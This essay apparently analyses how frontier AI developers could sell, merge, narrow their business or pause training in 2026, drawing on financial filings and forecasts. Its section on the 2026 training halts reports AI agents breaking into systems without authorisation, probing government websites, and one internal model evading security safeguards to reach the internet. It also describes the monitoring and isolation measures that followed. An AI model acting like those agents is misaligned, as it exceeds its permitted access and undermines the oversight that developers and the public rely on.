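A frontier AI developer tends to be worth most to the buyer who will spend least on safety, so an ordinary auction tends to favour the least careful bidder. A developer that wants a safer owner should therefore expect to accept a lower price. Directors of a public benefit corporation could probably justify doing so, but directors of an ordinary company selling control for cash would struggle to.

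Private or obscure buyers are not always worse. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster studied American greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016 and found that independent private firms were less likely to pollute than listed ones, while firms owned by private equity were about as likely to. How much the buyer stands to lose may matter more. Judson Boomhower, in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post a bond or insurance, so they could no longer escape the cost of damage by going bankrupt. Environmental outcomes among small producers improved substantially. A seller of AI models could ask for a similar guarantee, such as a large sum that a third party holds and the buyer forfeits if it drops its safety commitments.

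Oil wells are an imperfect comparison. Selling an AI model to a careless buyer is more dangerous than selling a well to one, because the buyer could copy the model or use it to overtake the rest of the industry, which isn't possible with a well.

The conditions a seller attaches survive some sales, and they last best when someone other than the buyer can enforce them and wants to. The seller could license its models for a few years at a time rather than sell them, or keep a special share with a veto over certain uses. It could also sign a contract giving a charity the right to enforce the terms after the seller is gone. A promise in the buyer's own principles is much weaker. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI eventually removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

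### Merger review and the concentration of power

American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Regulators measure a market's concentration with an index that adds up the squares of each company's percentage share. A market with three equal competitors scores about 3,333, and a merger between two of them raises the score by about 2,222. Under their 2023 guidelines, US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. The frontier AI market has more than three companies and people disagree about its boundaries, but a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would very likely exceed both thresholds.

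Regulators make an exception for a failing company if it can neither pay its debts nor reorganise in bankruptcy, and has tried in good faith to find a reasonable alternative buyer that would do less damage to competition. To use the exception, a developer would have to prove roughly what the financial plea asserts, which Anthropic could not do in late 2026.

Some deals avoid the problem of buying a company by hiring its staff and licensing its technology instead. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a small AI developer, including its chief executive, and paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. British regulators decided that this counted as a merger and cleared it. A frontier laboratory with thousands of employees would be harder to transfer this way without attracting attention.

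The public has reasons besides higher prices to fear a merger. If one developer dominates, dissatisfied safety researchers have fewer other places to work, and outsiders have fewer models to compare when checking the developer's claims. One bad chief executive could also do far more damage. Altman used this argument in 2026 when he wrote that the solution to AGI's "ring of power" was "for no one to have the ring", Euronews reports. The argument is convenient for him, since his company is one of the leaders. But OpenAI had also promised in its Charter to avoid unduly concentrating power, so merging to honour one of its commitments could have broken another. On the other hand, a government can supervise one laboratory more easily than five, and a company without close rivals has time to be careful if it wants to be.

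### Could a developer sell?

The board must approve a sale, and shareholders must also approve a sale of the whole company. The buyer must have enough money, be acceptable to regulators, and be safer than the seller. Few buyers could afford all of a company as valuable as Anthropic, and most of the plausible ones are competitors or suppliers. A smaller developer has many more options, as DeepMind did in 2014, and so does a large one willing to sell only its models or research division.

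No board could claim it had never thought of selling. Whether it could have known of a suitable buyer depends on whether it looked for one. Loral approached ten other manufacturers, which sets a modest standard for that search.

A sale is a good answer to the financial plea, since it pays the investors and most of the staff keep their jobs. The founders lose control, which is a real loss, but people in business often accept it for money. Whether a sale also answers the rival plea depends on the buyer. DeepMind's experience and the oil fields suggest that a seller should expect promises to weaken, and a firm that sincerely believes it is the most careful developer has good reason to refuse. Every other firm ought to have at least one potential buyer that it would trust more than itself. The least careful developer cannot use the rival plea to refuse a sale to a more careful one, although it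 is probably the firm least likely to admit that it is in that position.

### Could two developers merge?

A merger paid for in shares does not need a buyer with a trillion dollars, which is why Anthropic could be discussed as a partner for OpenAI in 2023, when Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion and OpenAI was worth $80 billion to $90 billion. A full merger of the two is probably not realistic at present, because it would need the consent of both boards, both sets of investors and the regulators, which would be hard to get. But neither company has much reason to assume that without asking, because a government worried about catastrophe might prefer one supervised laboratory to two that are racing.

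OpenAI was the first to put this option in writing. A merger would remove one competitor and leave investors with shares in the combined company, so the financial objection is no stronger against it than against a sale. The benefit to the public depends on which company's practices prevail and how many employees leave. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI is a reason to expect departures to be a problem. A merger would also concentrate power, to the detriment of people who had no say in the deal.

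A developer can do most of what OpenAI promised in its Charter without merging. It could stop training frontier models and give a more careful competitor its safety research, and perhaps some of its computing power, within the limits antitrust law places on agreements between rivals. The companies already cooperate a little. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that the three had been working together on safety for several weeks, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* describes a plan for each to look for flaws in the other's models. All three were still training their next models at the time. The Charter also called for OpenAI to stop competing, which a developer can do without a buyer or a partner's consent.

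## Dropping frontier training and living on narrower products

A developer that stopped competing at the frontier would need another source of revenue. It could narrow its business to what it can sell without frontier training. It would then keep its customers and its model weights, and its board could make the decision without asking shareholders.

### What is left to sell

The obvious product is the firm's existing models, which it has already paid to train and only needs to run. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. The firm could also train small models for particular jobs, such as transcribing calls or checking invoices, where good data matter more than vast computing power.

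A firm that drops frontier training could build applications on other companies' models. Microsoft and Amazon already do a lot of this, and their chief executives have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). This is easier for them than for most firms, because both own large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI and still have teams trying to build frontier models. A firm without such a stake would depend on a supplier that might launch a competing application. The firm's payments would also help fund the supplier's next model, unless it used open-weight models.

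Safety services, such as testing and monitoring other developers' systems, would suit a firm that worries about catastrophe. Today's independent evaluators are mostly charities and small companies, though, so the income might cover a safety team but would not pay for data centres.

A developer that stopped training could earn far more by renting out its spare computing capacity. SpaceX, which trains its own models, also rents chips to others, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) credits its AI business with its first profit as a listed company. SpaceX received $5.0 billion, over a third of its revenue, from one customer in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic.

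### How quickly an old model loses its customers

Azhar (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. This figure mostly reflects customers moving from one Claude model to the next. If Anthropic had stopped frontier training, those customers would have had no newer Claude to move to, so the figure doesn't imply that a developer that stopped would lose four-fifths of its sales within six months.

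Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reproduces a breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, based on billing data from Ramp, which issues credit cards to businesses. Claude Opus 4.8 had 28% and the more powerful but expensive Fable 5 only 8%, so plenty of customers will settle for less than the best model. But they spent much less on old models. Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all from the autumn of 2025, had 3% between them.

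Customers also switch between companies. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and in just over two weeks it took about 13% of business spending on AI, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Fable models. These figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, as cited in the Chinese news report *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (机器之心, 2026). Anthropic had more than half of the two companies' combined usage on OpenRouter from January to June, but only about 35% in the first week of September. Astra had been out for a few days at most by then, so earlier OpenAI releases must have caused much of the fall. OpenRouter's customers can also change models more easily than a bank that has built Claude into its software.

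Anthropic's revenue nevertheless grew by 47% that quarter, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In a market growing this fast, a firm can lose share for a while without losing income. After that, Anthropic would have little protection, because many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. By Kahn's figures, its customers had signed up for $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June, about two months' revenue at the third-quarter rate.

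No leading developer has frozen its best model and kept selling it, so any estimate of how fast revenue would fall is a guess. It might fall by 30% a year if most customers find the old model good enough and dislike switching, or by 80% a year if they abandon it as quickly as they did the models from autumn 2025.

### Firms that left the race

Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. Pi had many admirers but little revenue, and by March 2024 most of the company's roughly 70 employees were leaving for Microsoft. Inflection survived with much smaller ambitions. Its remaining staff turned to selling AI to businesses, and later that year the new chief executive, Sean White, said the company would no longer compete to build next-generation models.

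Adept was developing AI that could operate ordinary office software. In June 2024 it announced that continuing to build its own large models would have meant focusing much of its attention on raising money. Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and most of his team, and licensed the technology, reportedly for about $330 million. Investors had put in about $415 million. The remaining staff kept the company going, but it has attracted little notice since.

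Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google in August 2024 with about 30 of the startup's 130 employees, and Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that bought out the investors. Character.AI stopped training its own large models because of the cost and switched to openly available ones. It kept its millions of users, but several families sued over conversations that they blamed for their children's suicides or self-harm, and in November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats.

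The German developer Aleph Alpha narrowed its business without a technology giant hiring its team. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million of funding, although much of that was research money and promised orders rather than equity investment. Within a year its founder, Jonas Andrulis, had decided that a European language model was not enough of a business. The company turned to software that helps governments and manufacturers use any model they choose, and kept a research group working on smaller models. Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in 2025.

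That year 01.AI, the investor Kai-Fu Lee's Chinese company, also stopped training very large models. Much of the team that had trained them moved to Alibaba, and 01.AI began selling business software built on DeepSeek's models.

All five firms left frontier training largely because they could not afford it, whereas a firm making the financial plea says it cannot afford to leave. Both can be true, because these five had little revenue to lose and no obligation to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

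Google probably gained most from another firm's narrowing. Shazeer, who had helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, became a technical leader of Gemini, Google's frontier model. Google already employed thousands of AI researchers, so nobody can say how much he contributed to Gemini's later progress, but the price Google paid suggests that it expected a lot. Microsoft and Amazon seem to have gained less from their deals. Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman went on to lead Microsoft's own model-building, yet Microsoft still relies heavily on other companies' models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon was dropping most of its models in July to concentrate on a single frontier model, whereas the firms that narrowed gave up frontier training.

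Larger companies hired the researchers at Inflection, Adept and Character.AI as part of the deals that ended frontier training there. These cases are therefore weak evidence about a firm that chooses to narrow while it can still pay its people well. Aleph Alpha had no such mass departure, though its researchers were less sought after than Anthropic's would be.

### How long Anthropic's money would last

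Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November gives firmer figures than the early reports on its finances. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Rijo reports that its commitments had grown to $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing.

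Later that month, Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its public offering, more than first reported because the banks used their option to buy extra shares (Anthropic, 2026). It sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. That brings the total to about $249.5 billion, before subtracting fees and whatever Anthropic has spent since September.

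Anthropic cannot cancel its largest cloud contracts just because it needs less capacity. According to Sean, it must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves some of the capacity idle. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, though it can also drop capacity that Microsoft never delivers. Either side can cancel the SpaceX agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total either can be terminated or depends on something that has not happened yet, such as a supplier finding finance.

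Suppose Anthropic had stopped frontier training on 1 October 2026, with the November money already in the bank. It pays the $69.8 billion due in the first year. The conditional commitments then fall away, and it pays the remaining $616 billion in equal amounts over seven years, or $88 billion a year. Costs other than compute have been running at about $23 billion a year, excluding a charge for matching employees' donations, and the narrower company cuts them to $10 billion. It rents out no spare capacity. Revenue starts from the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, and its cash then runs down as follows:

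| | Revenue falls 30% a year | Revenue falls 80% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $250 billion | $250 billion |
| After one year | $217 billion | $183 billion |
| After two years | $153 billion | $88 billion |
| After three years | $78 billion | None |
| After four years | None | |

The money lasts nearly four years in the first case and nearly three in the second. The difference is small for such different rates of decline because the computing bills are much larger than the revenue in both cases. The real payment schedule is probably less even than this one, and some of the conditional contracts might survive, which would shorten both periods.

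When it ran out of cash, Anthropic would still owe roughly $350 billion in the first case and $440 billion in the second. To pay everything over the eight years, it would have to recover a little over half the cost of its commitments by renting out capacity or renegotiating, or nearly three-quarters if revenue fell by 80% a year.

Recovering half is plausible. If Kahn's figure is right, only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, so the company would have a lot of spare capacity if it stopped training. Short-notice compute is expensive enough that Anthropic might even profit from renting this capacity out, although rents would fall once it stopped buying and put so much on the market. The suppliers would have some reason to compromise, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft would lose both as suppliers and as shareholders if Anthropic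 went bankrupt. Google might, however, withhold some of the further $20 billion it has offered, which Zinner reports is partly tied to revenue targets.

Anthropic had a stronger financial argument for continuing frontier research before November, because investors would hardly have put $117.6 billion into a company that had just announced it was ending that research. Now that they have invested, they cannot reclaim the money merely because the board changes strategy, though they could sue if the board had already planned the change and hidden it from them.

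### OpenAI's weaker position

OpenAI would probably find narrowing harder. Willison cites Financial Times figures that put its annualised revenue at just over $40 billion in August, compared with $65 billion for Anthropic in July. Investors have also been less eager to fund OpenAI. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, which is more than four times its annualised revenue in August. A few months later, OpenAI reportedly gave investors a much lower target of about $600 billion by 2030.

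The drop from one figure to the other suggests that much of the larger sum was planned spending rather than money OpenAI was obliged to pay. If so, ending frontier training would be the quickest way for OpenAI to save money, as it was for Character.AI. If most of the commitments are binding, narrowing could bankrupt OpenAI sooner than it would Anthropic. OpenAI would have to disclose the cancellation terms before outsiders could tell which is true and properly judge its financial argument.

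### CVS and cigarettes

The American pharmacy chain CVS announced in February 2014 that it would stop selling tobacco, and it did so that September. It expected to lose about $2 billion of sales a year, including the other things smokers bought on the same visits. That was roughly 1.6% of its 2013 revenue of about $127 billion. Total revenue rose to $139 billion in 2014, mainly because its business of managing prescription benefits grew.

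After CVS stopped selling cigarettes, households that had bought them only at CVS became 38% more likely to stop buying them altogether, according to a 2017 study by Jennifer Polinski and colleagues, some of whom worked for CVS. Rival pharmacies still sold cigarettes, and many customers bought them elsewhere, as the replacement argument would predict, but the inconvenience seems to have been enough to make some people quit. An AI developer could expect less of this effect, since its customers can often switch to a competitor by changing a few lines of code.

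Anthropic would also be giving up far more than CVS did, because frontier models are most of what it sells, while tobacco was a sideline for CVS. Even if Anthropic's revenue fell by only 30% in the first year, it would lose $20 billion in revenue, and the decline would continue. CVS is still good evidence that a profitable listed company can drop a harmful product without ruining itself. The frontier developer most like CVS is Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising.

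### Narrowing under the four questions

A majority of Anthropic's board could choose to narrow the business. The directors could hardly claim they didn't know about this option, since five other firms have publicly taken it.

Under the financial plea, narrowing is a reasonable alternative only if it saves the company from failure. Anthropic's cash would delay failure by about three years, and renting out enough capacity might prevent it. Failure three years away is not immediate in Lord Bingham's sense, because it leaves plenty of time to renegotiate contracts and look for customers to rent the capacity. Anthropic could not say that its suppliers would refuse better terms unless it had asked them.

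Anthropic also created much of the pressure itself. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it signed its agreements with SpaceX between May and October 2026. Amodei published his call for pacing in September, during that period. In the week between the two versions of the prospectus, the minimum Anthropic owed Google rose by nearly $7 billion. Anthropic can reply that it needed some of this capacity to serve its existing customers. But it told investors that it must grow rapidly to pay for what it has ordered, and because it chose to take on those bills, it is badly placed to cite them as the reason it can't slow down.

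Shareholders would bear a large part of the losses. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that the offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Most of that value presumably depends on future models. Many researchers would leave, and some other employees would lose their jobs. These losses would be no worse than those from closing, and probably smaller, since some of the business would continue.

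Under the rival plea, narrowing is better than closing because the company keeps its model weights and safety team. But it still gives up its chance of leading, so the argument that rivals would take its place applies in full. The spare chips could also end up with rivals. To recover half the cost of its commitments, Anthropic would have to rent the chips to customers that need enormous amounts of computing power, and most of those are other frontier developers. If it cancelled its agreements with SpaceX instead, the chips would go back to the company that trains the Grok models.

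Anthropic could rent the chips to hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses, but they would probably take less and pay less than rival AI firms. So the more money Anthropic recovered, the more it would probably help its competitors. That would be a respectable reason to reject narrowing if Anthropic had tried to find safer customers and could show that its rivals were more dangerous. A firm that rejects narrowing only on financial grounds can't use this reason, because it has no objection to its rivals having the chips.

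## Pausing frontier training alone

A developer that pauses can keep its researchers and chips and start again later, whereas one that narrows its business gives up frontier training for good and has to find a use for its spare chips, probably with its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI each halted some of their training twice in 2026 without waiting for anyone else, so a company can clearly pause alone. How much they stopped is less clear, because people use "pause" for four different acts.

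The mildest option is to withhold a release. The developer finishes a model but keeps it private or gives it only to selected customers, as Anthropic did earlier in 2026 with Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws. This limits misuse by outsiders, but the developer's own staff can still use the model, including to build the next one. It is not really a pause, because training continues.

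A developer can instead halt one kind of training. It can stop reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for some models and continue everything else. It can also delay the next large pretraining run, the first stage, in which a new model learns to predict text. That postpones the next generation of models, but researchers can keep testing better methods on small ones. The most drastic option is to stop all work on capabilities, including small experiments. Neither company announced anything that drastic in 2026.

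News reports often conflate delaying training with delaying a release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) summarised the company's November decision as a delayed release, although Anthropic had put off training a model that did not yet exist.

### The halts of 2026

The first three halts followed incidents in which AI agents, often during tests, got into computer systems or acted on the internet without authorisation.

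OpenAI was the first to act. Right after the Hugging Face break-in in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored this work piece by piece. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these pauses. When it was published on 18 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution, because it had decided on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might be good enough at hacking to reach "Critical", the top level in its safety rules.

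Smaller training runs continued throughout, so eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* fairly called the pause "narrower than the word implies". OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. This extra use continues after the halt ends. Astra still went on sale on 3 September and sold well, so the halt can't have done OpenAI much commercial harm.

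Anthropic disclosed its own pause the week Astra came out. According to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. Like OpenAI, it paused reinforcement learning. The known burden on the company is mostly staff time and inconvenience. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, and it now cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company was still insisting its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. If "several weeks" means three or more, the pause had probably begun by then.

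In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) mentioned in November that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September. This delay was separate from the two-week halt. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reported the new halt on 26 September and counted it as OpenAI's second in three months.

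Reports differ about what prompted the halt. Condon links it to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer, while Lotz links it to an internal model that got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Lotz's explanation fits the way the halt ended. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems on 23 October, after barring internet access during frontier training.

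The September halt therefore lasted about four weeks, and it was broader than the first because it covered internal use of the models as well as training. OpenAI later said that pausing had done real harm to its competitive position, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) (roughly, "Claude delays training its new model, and ChatGPT urges everyone to ease off"). The harm can't have been crippling, because within a month of resuming OpenAI had the second-highest-scoring model on Artificial Analysis's index.

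No incident prompted Anthropic's second halt. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the main purpose is to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. CyberScoop reports that he may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to 爱范儿, while more than 100 technical staff move from capabilities to safety.

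Amodei also promised an experimental waiting period of 14 days after Anthropic finishes training any model that "advances the frontier". During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for capabilities research, but it may use it for safety research after a safety assessment.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay, reaching $98.85, well above the $83 offering price, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading proves little, and the essay announcing the delay also contained a good deal of other news. Still, Anthropic will struggle to argue that its investors forbid delays when its shares rose after it announced one.

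Almost everything known about the length and scope of these halts comes from the companies themselves. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks refining those models anyway. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the halts were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

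### How six weeks can shrink to three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks, one of Anthropic's measures, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. Roughly, an AI system's capability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficient the training methods are. Researchers improve the methods by running experiments with help from existing AI systems. Better systems give more help, so the methods improve faster and produce even better systems.

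Anthropic's delay interrupts only one part of this loop. Its researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the run that starts in January will use better methods than a November run could have. They lose only the extra help the new model would have given them in that time. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one. Getting it 42 days late would then lose them 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of research. The full calculation is more complicated, but this is the main reason a long delay can have such a small effect.

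For the same reason, annawang (2026) recommends restricting the use of a new model inside the company while letting training continue, in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. Stopping training alone creates what she calls an algorithmic overhang, in which better methods build up during the halt and all go into the next run at once. Under her scheme, the developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and the waiting period would start on that date. An outsider could then check that the company had waited, which would partly address Adler's complaint.

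Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than its six-week delay but would achieve more if the company kept it up, because it would apply to one new model after another. Researchers would always be working with slightly older models, so each generation would arrive a little late and the delays would add up. The effect grows as AI does more of the research, and AI already does a good deal of it. 爱范儿 reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year, mostly because of AI use inside the company.

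In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. The table shows their results alongside Lifland's median estimates for two earlier milestones, and includes the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

| | AI does all AI research (Lifland) | AI does nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
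|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

These figures are uncertain. Lifland describes his as midpoints of wide ranges, and he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. His figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he acknowledges is generous. Anthropic has promised to wait only for models that advance the frontier, and only as an experiment. The two analyses use the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and nobody has yet observed the later stages that the model describes. If Anthropic waits alone, a competitor could reach a milestone first, in which case the world would gain less time than Anthropic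 lost.

A pause can do some good without changing any of these dates. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, distinguishes three things that safe development needs: progress on safety, the ability to judge risks, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Lifland's estimate of two or three days concerns only how long dangerous capabilities are held back. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the public would benefit even if the next model were just as capable and arrived almost as early.

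The small estimate also weakens the case against pausing. If a six-week delay sets Anthropic's progress back by only a few days, it can hardly give a careless rival a decisive lead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right commercially, since customers will wait longer for the next Claude.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

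Anthropic once went further, promising in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, to pause training of more powerful models whenever their capabilities outran its ability to carry out the required safety measures. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic broadened the exception in the 2024 revision of its safety policy. It said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same level of danger without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. This is the replacement argument, but Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall danger publicly if it used the exception.

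In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned the firm promise in version 3.0 of the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. *The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary on the change, describes it as a move from a "unilateral hard stop" towards a more flexible system of roadmaps and reports.

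Anthropic's new policy still includes a narrower commitment that applies if the company is ahead. According to an appendix quoted in a reader's comment on the short story *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, Anthropic will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or, in the reader's paraphrase, until it has used up its lead.

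The value of that promise depends on the size of Anthropic's lead. If competitors are three weeks behind, as they roughly were in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic has to be willing to stop for only three weeks, however bad the evidence about its model. If Anthropic is in second place, the promise requires nothing. The original version would have applied in both cases, which are when a company is most tempted to take risks.

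Anthropic can fairly reply that circumstances changed. A company might promise in 2023 to stop on its own, hoping that competitors would promise the same and governments would make everyone comply, and then find itself nearly alone. But Anthropic already had serious competitors when it made the promise, and the danger of being overtaken was obvious. It also planned publicly for a pause for more than two years, so it can't claim that it never considered one.

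Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that if Anthropic ever ceased to believe that it could build AI safely, "we would stop" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). These statements are compatible if he means that halting AI development worldwide is infeasible, but not if he means that Anthropic could not halt its own.

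### The argument over three months

Around mid-2026, some of Anthropic's critics proposed a much larger pause than any that followed. Under their proposal, Anthropic would stop all capabilities work for about three months, move all its staff to safety work and let outsiders verify that it had done so. It would also say publicly that there was now a significant risk of building an AI that nobody could control, and ask its competitors to join in.

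Supporters expected a pause by Anthropic to put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose chief executives have both suggested they would stop if others did. They also thought governments would find it harder to dismiss the danger once a leading company had given up three months of progress over it. As evidence, they noted that after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office called for a German AI safety institute. They thought less careful developers could not catch up much in so short a time. They also did not assume that Anthropic would lose customers, since its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions seemed to have helped its business.

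Opponents doubted that the pause would spread. Anthropic's influence over governments and other companies rests partly on its products and market share, and opponents feared it would lose both while its rivals carried on. They also thought a pause could work as a signal only once. Anthropic's worry about Mythos was specific, easy to understand and partly fixable, and large banks told the US Treasury that the model was a serious matter. By contrast, a three-month pause over a general fear of losing control of AI might, if it achieved little, persuade politicians that the fear was exaggerated. Some opponents preferred to pause later, when more researchers at more companies might support it.

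The halts that autumn plainly show that a short pause can work as a signal more than once. OpenAI announced two within three months and said it expected to "hit pause" again, and newspapers treated Anthropic's second halt as major news. It is harder to say whether one company's pause puts pressure on others. Anthropic disclosed its first halt about two weeks after OpenAI did, which looks like the beginning of a cascade, but both companies had suffered incidents in July and each had reason to stop anyway. More than 1,100 employees of leading developers had also signed an open letter asking for a way to slow down, and some people in the industry credited the letter. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rivals by 11 September, but OpenAI's own incidents could explain that too.

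RogerDearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, uses rough figures to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anybody else does. On those figures, stopping alone is a bad bet, even though a 20% chance of disaster is appalling. This is the strongest version of the argument that rivals would continue anyway, and it depends entirely on the gap between the two figures.

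Critics reasonably reply that it matters who leads only if the difficulty of alignment falls in a middle range, where a careful company would succeed and a careless one would fail. If a sufficiently capable AI can solve alignment largely by itself, whichever company leads will use it for that, because no company wants to lose control of its own systems. If alignment is too hard for anyone to solve at racing speed, Anthropic will fail along with the rest. Amodei's case for a race to the top assumes that the difficulty is in the middle range. Lifland is more pessimistic and expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. On his view, three months of extra safety work would achieve little directly, and the pause would be worthwhile mainly for its effect on other people.

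The critics' reply does leave out misuse. A developer could keep perfect control of its model and still sell it to people who want to build weapons, and companies' safeguards against such misuse differ greatly.

### A short pause under the four questions

Both companies could pause for a few weeks, since both did. Neither needed a shareholder vote, and each almost certainly knew about the option once the other had announced a halt.

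A short pause also avoids the financial harm that companies cite as a reason not to pause. OpenAI launched a successful model soon after its first halt, and Anthropic completed the largest public offering on record less than three months after disclosing its own halt. OpenAI struggled to raise money in December, but it had been financially weaker than Anthropic for some time, and the halts may not have contributed to the difficulty. The disruptions that the companies describe, such as delayed research, extra monitoring and engineers moved to other work, are a normal part of making a dangerous product more safely.

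The rival plea can be tested with the earlier invented figures (a 40% chance that the firm leads, a 5% risk if it does and 15% if a rival does), which gave an overall risk of 11%. Suppose a six-week pause cuts the firm's chance of leading to 38%. If nothing else changes, the overall risk rises to 11.2%. The firm can offset that increase by using the six weeks to cut its own risk from 5% to just under 4.5%. If it expects to cut its risk further, the pause makes the public safer even if no rival responds.

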